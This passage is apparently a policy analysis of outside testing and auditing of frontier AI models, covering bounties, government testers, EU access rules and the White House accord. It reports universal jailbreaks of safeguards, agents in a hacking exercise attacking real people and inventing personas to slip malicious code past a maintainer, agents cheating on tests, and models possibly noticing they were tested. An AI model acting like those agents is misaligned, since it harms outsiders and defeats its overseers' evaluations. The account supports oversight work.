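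The rewards are probably too low to pay for long investigations. In Anthropic's week-long test in February 2025, the $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 for each hour participants spent, and 335 of the 339 won nothing. The test still attracted plenty of effort because many took part for fun or recognition. A specialist in biological weapons might have declined, because their time costs far more and they cannot easily boast about the result.

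OpenAI's November changes include a five-level loyalty scheme that pays bonuses on future reports. The scheme encourages skilled people to come back and learn the system, but it also gives them a financial reason not to quarrel with the company in public. That pressure is likely to be small for a hobbyist and larger for someone who lives on bounties.

Secrecy gives the company its strongest control over the results. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty required participants to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. There is a good safety reason to keep a working prompt secret, but much less reason to hide whether anyone succeeded, how many people tried and how long they took. Anthropic published all of this for its test without giving attackers much help.

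A company can also let someone else run the contest. In the spring of 2025 the security firm Gray Swan held a public competition, whose backers included Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Because the same people attacked many companies' models under the same rules, no single company could make its product look good by narrowing the scope. The backers still had some influence because they provided money and models.

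An uninvited researcher who turns down a company's bounty can sometimes publish without asking anyone's permission, which few invited testers can do before a model's release. That freedom is of little use if the company protects researchers from lawsuits and bans only when they accept the bounty's confidentiality rules. Companies could promise not to sue or ban any good-faith researcher who gives them fair warning and keeps dangerous details private, and ask for longer silence only from those who take the bounty.

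## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers in Britain and the United States have had much deeper access to the same companies' safeguards than bounty hunters, who mostly see what any customer sees. Government testers also need the companies' consent.

### Two bodies that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in November 2023. It cannot force a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it this power would take legislation. The government relies on agreements instead, and those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

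The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under these agreements, NIST planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's present job comes from the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told it to work with leading American developers to protect businesses from AI security risks. The plan is a policy document and gives CAISI no power over a company that refuses to cooperate.

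The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, mentions a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably CAISI under a new name.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded than CAISI, its US counterpart. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched with £100 million in 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor for 2024.

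Both bodies can publish at least some of what they find. In December 2024 they released a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, with a detailed technical report, and in July 2026 a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes results from its tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) draws on such tests and warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

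When government testers found weaknesses in companies' safeguards in 2025, they left the companies to publish most of the details. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account that September. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to those accounts, as does NIST's statement. Keeping a working attack secret is sensible, but the public learned how serious the failures were mainly from the companies themselves.

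### From report to re-test

Three tests of OpenAI's safeguards ended quite differently.

| Safeguards tested | Access | Time from report to fix | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 (CAISI) | Early access, then the released product | One business day | None mentioned |
| Biology safeguards, May to August 2025 (British institute) | Unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies | Not published | Yes, in repeated rounds |
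| GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, 2026 (British institute) | Safeguards for public use, with a set of prohibited requests from OpenAI | Not published | A configuration problem prevented it |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control that computer for the session and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester with only a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion.

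OpenAI fixed the problem in one business day but doesn't mention CAISI repeating the attack afterwards. Because the attack worked only some of the time, a single repeat would not have been enough to confirm the fix. Suppose a hasty fix had cut the success rate from 50% to 10%. Five more attempts would all fail 59% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the vulnerability was fixed. The tester would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

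In its work on biology safeguards, the British institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety-monitoring models, switch off individual safeguards and continue testing after doing things that would normally get an account banned. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced bans and how it trained its filters.

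By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one. It also reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. The institute had helped to strengthen them, so it was partly judging its own work, as METR later was when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

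Both governments' testers also attacked several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the testers models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with a list of known weaknesses and direct access to the filters' scores. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the whole safeguard instead of blocking that one attack. This is the most thorough response in any of these cases, because it dealt with a class of weakness. Anthropic hasn't published how long the restructuring took or whether the testers tried the same attack on the new design.

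The Decoder reports that the British institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration issue, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the changes worked.

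The testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, gives some reason for pessimism. The security firm Penligent quotes OpenAI's documentation as stating that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against each one. The institute expected further testing to find similar attacks, and OpenAI launched the model. Each fix could have passed a re-test while the general weakness remained. The institute could tell OpenAI this but had no power to delay the launch.

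### What a government adds

Government testers' clearest advantage is their access to secret information. In 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state testers are uniquely able to bring national security information into their evaluations, and Anthropic likewise values their expertise in intelligence analysis. To judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, for example, it helps to know what real attackers have tried and where they got stuck. An intelligence agency may know this, while a private tester usually has to guess. But a government can't publish the intelligence behind such a verdict, so readers would have to take the verdict on trust, much as they have to trust METR on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

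Government testers also don't depend on fees from the companies they test. In the inequality from the Gujarat section, this removes the most obvious part of *L*, the income an auditor loses by reporting a failure. The testers still face pressure to keep their access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute's approach centres on seeing the most advanced models before release, and that it relies on the companies' goodwill for this. The access agreements are also part of broader deals between the British government and the companies. A minister who wants an AI company to invest in Britain may not welcome a harsh report about its latest model, even if nobody tells the testers to soften it.

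Ministers can also change what the testers look for. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The narrower remit may well have made the institute better at testing for weapons and hacking, but other testers have to look for the harms it dropped.

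### Seventeen days without new American models

In September 2026 the British institute lost access when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The reason had little to do with the institute's work. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports an official's explanation that the developers are American and that the White House treats every new frontier model this way. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

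Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on September 22. The institute could still test such models after release. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that it would miss the period before launch, when a company can still change its safeguards. All the repeated rounds of testing on OpenAI's biology safeguards up to August 2025 took place in or close to that period.

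The Trump administration then reversed the decision, the Telegraph reported on October 11. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The interruption lasted 17 days and showed that a company's consent may not be enough, because the institute also needs the consent of a foreign government.

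The same administration has shown that the government can restrict a model after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, with the jailbreak addressed. None of the tests described above had a comparable effect on a company's product. But the White House imposed the restrictions, not CAISI, so they don't show that CAISI can make a company fix the problems CAISI finds.

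OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI. It proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI providing the lasting capacity to do so. The proposal is also part of OpenAI's case for a single national regime, which would suit a company that now has to follow several states' laws. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its October document that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", whereas the European Union's AI Office already has legal powers over them.

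### The British institute's own incident

On the morning of July 28, 2026, the British institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people. Within about an hour of the alert, the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted the exercise on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

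In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

The institute stresses that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, but Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, since only one of the 10 bad runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave again, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

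Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The institute had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning, because on July 21, four days before the first of these actions, it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

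The most avoidable gap was in monitoring. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. The institute had no system for watching the exercise as it ran, so the alert came three days later from general network security. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

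Turning off filters and allowing internet access makes a test more informative, as Charnock and colleagues argued for helpful-only models, but it also makes the test more dangerous to people outside it. A maintainer of free software had not agreed to any of this. Auditors who ask companies for deeper access, including government bodies, should therefore expect to show that they can contain what they receive.

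The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and the environments they run in. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. The process took about two months. As with most of the companies' fixes, the assurance comes from the organisation that made the changes. In August the institute was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR.

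In a new test the institute published in September, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October the institute and Anthropic both identified Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were in a test, in which case their good results are poor evidence of how they would behave outside one.

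## The European Union's rule on access for outside evaluators

In Britain and the United States, government testers see an unreleased model only if its maker agrees. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents and access to models, and an accompanying code of practice also commits companies to give independent evaluators access. The strictest rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

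The Act obliges a company to evaluate such a model and try to break its safeguards, but lets the company use its own staff. The first draft of the code added outside testing, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported, and the final text of July 2025 kept it. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, so a company that refuses to sign could argue that its own tests are enough.

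### When a company must bring in outsiders

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. Besides its own tests, it must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can forgo external evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Similar benchmark scores are one of the criteria for comparability, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In both cases the company has to justify the omission to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that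 enforces these rules.

Companies could easily use the second exception, because few organisations can do this work. A company that starts looking late, or sets security requirements that only one or two evaluators can meet, may be able to report truthfully that it found nobody.

The code also defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Accenture could have trouble meeting this definition because of its Claude business, and even METR could, because it relies on free access to models.

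Once the model is on sale, the company must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning either version produces. The company chooses these evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not train its models on their tests without permission.

It also may not sue them or ban their accounts over their testing or publications, provided they meet five conditions. They must not:

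- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws

Under that procedure, the company can delay publication for at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless disclosure would make the danger materially worse or there is a similarly exceptional reason. This is an improvement on a bug bounty that lets the company decide when a researcher may speak. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access to, so it probably gives little protection to people who test a model uninvited.

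### What "appropriate" means

The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this standard by following best practice, adopting the state of the art, or using something more innovative. Best practice means the method that AI companies themselves accept as best at the time. If they all gave outside evaluators one week of access through a chat window, a company could try to defend that as best practice.

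The code limits this in two ways. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. It also sets one firm number, 20 business days for most model evaluations. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 would have fallen short of that, while xAI's tests of Grok 4 would have met it.

The code is less exact about what information evaluators should get. They should receive the model's specification and standing instructions, training data, test sets and earlier results where these suit the risk and the test. Access may also extend to the model's internal activity. The code doesn't specify which of these each evaluation requires.

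### What the AI Office can do

The companies' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect a year later. The Act lets the office demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million.

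The Act's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, but lawmakers postponed other parts. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027.

The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two sets of questions, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency. On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's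 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests the Commission had so far only asked questions. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and said the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

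Staffing may be the tighter limit. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 staff for the office's safety unit alone, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The rules also may not cover models that a company keeps internal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Under the code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of that attack, and the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is unclear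 whether the deadline applied.

### Three numbered levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed replacing "appropriate" with terms that companies and evaluators could write into a contract. Their proposal has three dimensions: access to the model, information and time. They sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box methods. They divide information into training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the company's own test results, and safeguards, and a company can disclose each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For training data, minimal disclosure is a list of topics that the company included or left out. Substantial disclosure adds the proportion of material with dangerous uses, and comprehensive disclosure covers the contents of the datasets and how staff selected them, with some ability to search.

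They then combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, visible reasoning, early snapshots, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
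| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter scores | Settings for tools and data access, full description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Internal activity, custom training methods, direct access to the filters | Contents of datasets, complete internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

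AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. They match it to the state of the art because companies have granted parts of it before. OpenAI, for example, had let outsiders train a model on their own data by 2023. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed commercial model.

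The names of the levels are a little misleading. The paper describes AL1 as giving "minimal information", but evaluators at that level learn how the filters work, which is substantial information on the paper's own scale. It also describes AL1 evaluators as short of time and AL2 evaluators as having longer, although both get 20 days. In practice, some outsiders receive less than AL1. Apollo and the British institute, for example, had less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than AL1 requires.

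Which access level the code requires is also open to argument. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the legal minimum because it corresponds to best practice. Under the code's opening principles, however, appropriate measures will often require the state of the art, so AL2 seems a more natural starting point for a model whose risk nobody can rule out. The AI Office could settle this by publishing guidance.

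The levels are useful mainly as options to combine, since a company can offer AL2 access to the model with AL1 information. More access on one dimension only partly makes up for less on another. Word probabilities can save time because evaluators need fewer questions to get a precise result, but no amount of documentation will let a black-box tester reliably find a backdoor. The scheme is weak on training data, because evaluators see the contents only at AL3, although in Anthropic's planted-fault game the winning teams had access to the data and the losing team did not.

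### A test that needs AL2

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a coding model would plant a security hole. The evaluator writes a prompt that the model must answer with A, for safe code, or B, for code with the hole. In this invented example, the true rate of B is one in a million.

At AL1 the evaluator can only send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often B appears. After 10,000 attempts there is about a 1% chance of having seen B at least once, so the model will almost certainly seem never to produce it. The evaluator would need about three million attempts on that one prompt for a 95% chance of seeing B.

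At AL2, the evaluator asks the model once and reads the probability it assigns to B. If customers' agents faced this choice 20 million times a day, a one-in-a-million rate would mean about 20 security holes a day, so the difference between "never" and "almost never" matters.

The method works best for short answers. If the model reasons before answering, the probability holds only for that reasoning, so the evaluator has to average over many samples of reasoning. The method also gives no information about prompts the evaluator did not try. The other main benefit of AL2 is that evaluators may train the model. In the British sandbagging game, training exposed a model that was hiding its abilities.

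### The security objection

Word probabilities help evaluators measure a model, but companies hesitate to share them because a skilled outsider can also use them to work out details of the model's size and design, which can help a competitor copy it. Researchers have already recovered part of a commercial language model this way.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to map such risks. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means that the harm would be significantly harder to bring about without that access, and "low" that the access contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

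| Access | Stealing the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

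Permission to change the model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Every kind carries some risk, though, and an attacker could use even a list of test results to find weak safeguards. Stolen passwords and keys, and access that continues after the work ends, increase almost all the other risks.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They describe how useful access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents in the report did not involve evaluators. One similar case occurred in February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Meta had distributed copies of the model,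 which none of the three access levels requires.

### Two attacks on METR

The best evidence on evaluators' security comes from an account that METR (2026) published of two attacks on its own systems.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI-written app was supposed to make visitors log in, but a flaw silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, the code that lets software use a company's models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of access to a developer's models.

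METR missed this for reasons specific to evaluators. Its staff were used to enormous usage and strange error messages, because testing unreleased models produces both. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so it received no bill and the key had no spending limit.

The second attack came in May. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They probed its public systems with AI agents and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive material from private ones. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no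 sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private.

The intruder in March got access only to models that any customer could buy. If the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the intruder would have had it for three weeks. This is the strongest argument for caution, especially because smaller evaluators are unlikely to do better than METR, which is well funded and already held a security certification.

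But the causes in these two cases were a key in the wrong place, a broken login and a misfiled dataset, which fit the risks of stolen keys and accidental leaks in the matrix. Neither case involved reconstructing a model from its internals. They are therefore stronger reasons to control how an evaluator connects and what it stores than to limit its access to the model's internals.

### Safer access and what it costs the auditor

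A company can keep the model on its own servers and have evaluators work on its premises or its laptops. A key that worked only on such a machine would have been useless to the intruder in March. The arrangement is less convenient for evaluators, who have to travel and may be unable to run their own software, and they may also lose some privacy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), writing about remote evaluations, therefore look for safeguards that protect the evaluator as well as the company's data.

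Access that expires automatically limits the damage from a stolen key, but it makes repeating a test or checking a fix harder unless the company agrees to reopen the same version. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have stable access to a model even after the company has replaced it, which conflicts with a strict cut-off. A workable compromise would be short-lived keys that the evaluator can renew throughout an agreed period, including time for a re-test.

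Companies can also forbid evaluators to take data away, which would have kept private transcripts out of METR's database. But the evaluator must then leave its evidence with the company it is judging, and may be unable to show a second auditor how it reached its verdict. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy of the evidence.

Secure enclaves, a more ambitious option, are protected areas of a computer in which software can process data without exposing it to the people who run the machine. In principle, an evaluator could run an agreed analysis on the weights without seeing them, and the company would not see the evaluator's test questions. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that all parties must be online at once. Enclaves also suit planned tests better than exploration, because an evaluator who notices something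 odd cannot freely look through other files to investigate it.

Some precautions have almost no downside. After the March theft, METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could. A company could also set a spending limit on every key it issues. At worst, a legitimate test would stop for an hour while someone raised the limit.

Evaluators must follow strict security protocols to qualify under the European rules, so every additional requirement also reduces the number of qualified evaluators. The rules let a company go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one. Public money for evaluators' security would help keep that exception rare.

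### From a finding to the company's documents

Companies that sign the code keep two documents up to date. The framework sets out how the company manages systemic risk in general. In the Model Report, the company argues that the risk from a particular model is acceptable, and it must normally give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale.

The Model Report must explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed, why the company chose them, and what access and resources they had. It must also include their reports, where available and as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators must keep control over publishing their findings. A publication veto like the one in OpenAI's contracts seems hard to reconcile with that control.

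Suppose that on March 1 an evaluator tells a company about a prompt that gets its model to help attack a power grid, and the company's Model Report had treated such help as very unlikely. The company can normally delay publication of the finding until about mid-April. If the finding materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable, the company must reassess the risk and update the report within a "reasonable" time. If the company changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the new version. The AI Office then receives the updated report within five business days after the company approves it internally.

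If the finding also casts doubt on the framework, for example by showing that staff skipped a required test, the company must review the framework early instead of waiting for the yearly review. It must record where it broke its own rules and why, plan a remedy if it might break them again, and list any changes to the framework with reasons. Even without a new finding, the company generally has to update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months.

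This is more than any voluntary arrangement has promised, but it leaves some gaps. The rule doesn't quantify "reasonable". The rules on updates don't require the evaluator who found the flaw to repeat the attack after the fix. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office sees much more, because companies must send it the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company therefore can't withhold its own evidence on grounds of commercial secrecy. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaved in one conversation out of 50, five random samples would include no misbehavior about 90% of the time. The office can ask for many more samples, provided it has the staff to read them.

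## The White House accord and the proposal for graded audits

A company that breaks the European Union's AI Act risks a fine. The United States has no comparable federal law, but on September 29, 2026, six American companies promised President Donald Trump that they would hire outside auditors. They made the promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of text and one of signatures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

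### Four commitments and no penalties

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

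- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
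- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this, receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed

Because the commitments apply during training, they should also cover models that a company never releases, which the European rules may not.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signers accepted, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Writing for the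 libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves some questions unanswered.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know best what is practical, but they share an interest in setting standards that all six already meet.

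### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. (The list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought.)

| Deadline | What each company promised |
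|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

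Oddly, the deadline for appointing an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check. Four weeks is also very little time to find a qualified auditor, check for conflicts of interest and negotiate access. A company in a hurry will probably turn to a firm it already works with, which is less likely to be independent.

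As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, show it nothing until the summer and still meet the deadline. Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators working on its premises, may not need to do anything new.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that inspects paperwork or a research group that attacks the model. The accord also doesn't define independence, so both a consultancy that resells the company's products and a nonprofit that takes no money from the company might qualify as independent.

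What the auditor has to show is just as unclear. One signer might pay for three weeks of testing on its public chatbot, and another might let auditors inspect its internal monitoring for a year. Both could then announce that an independent auditor had found that their controls worked. The board committee receives the auditor's report, but the company has not promised to give it to the government or the public.

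Some of the most prominent calls for stricter rules come from firms that would profit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain if companies could hire only accredited auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues had proposed answers to most of these questions in January 2026, eight months before the accord. (They have interests too. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could be hired for such audits, though not every contributor endorses every claim.)

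The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a company's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing the public chatbot alone would not count as an audit.

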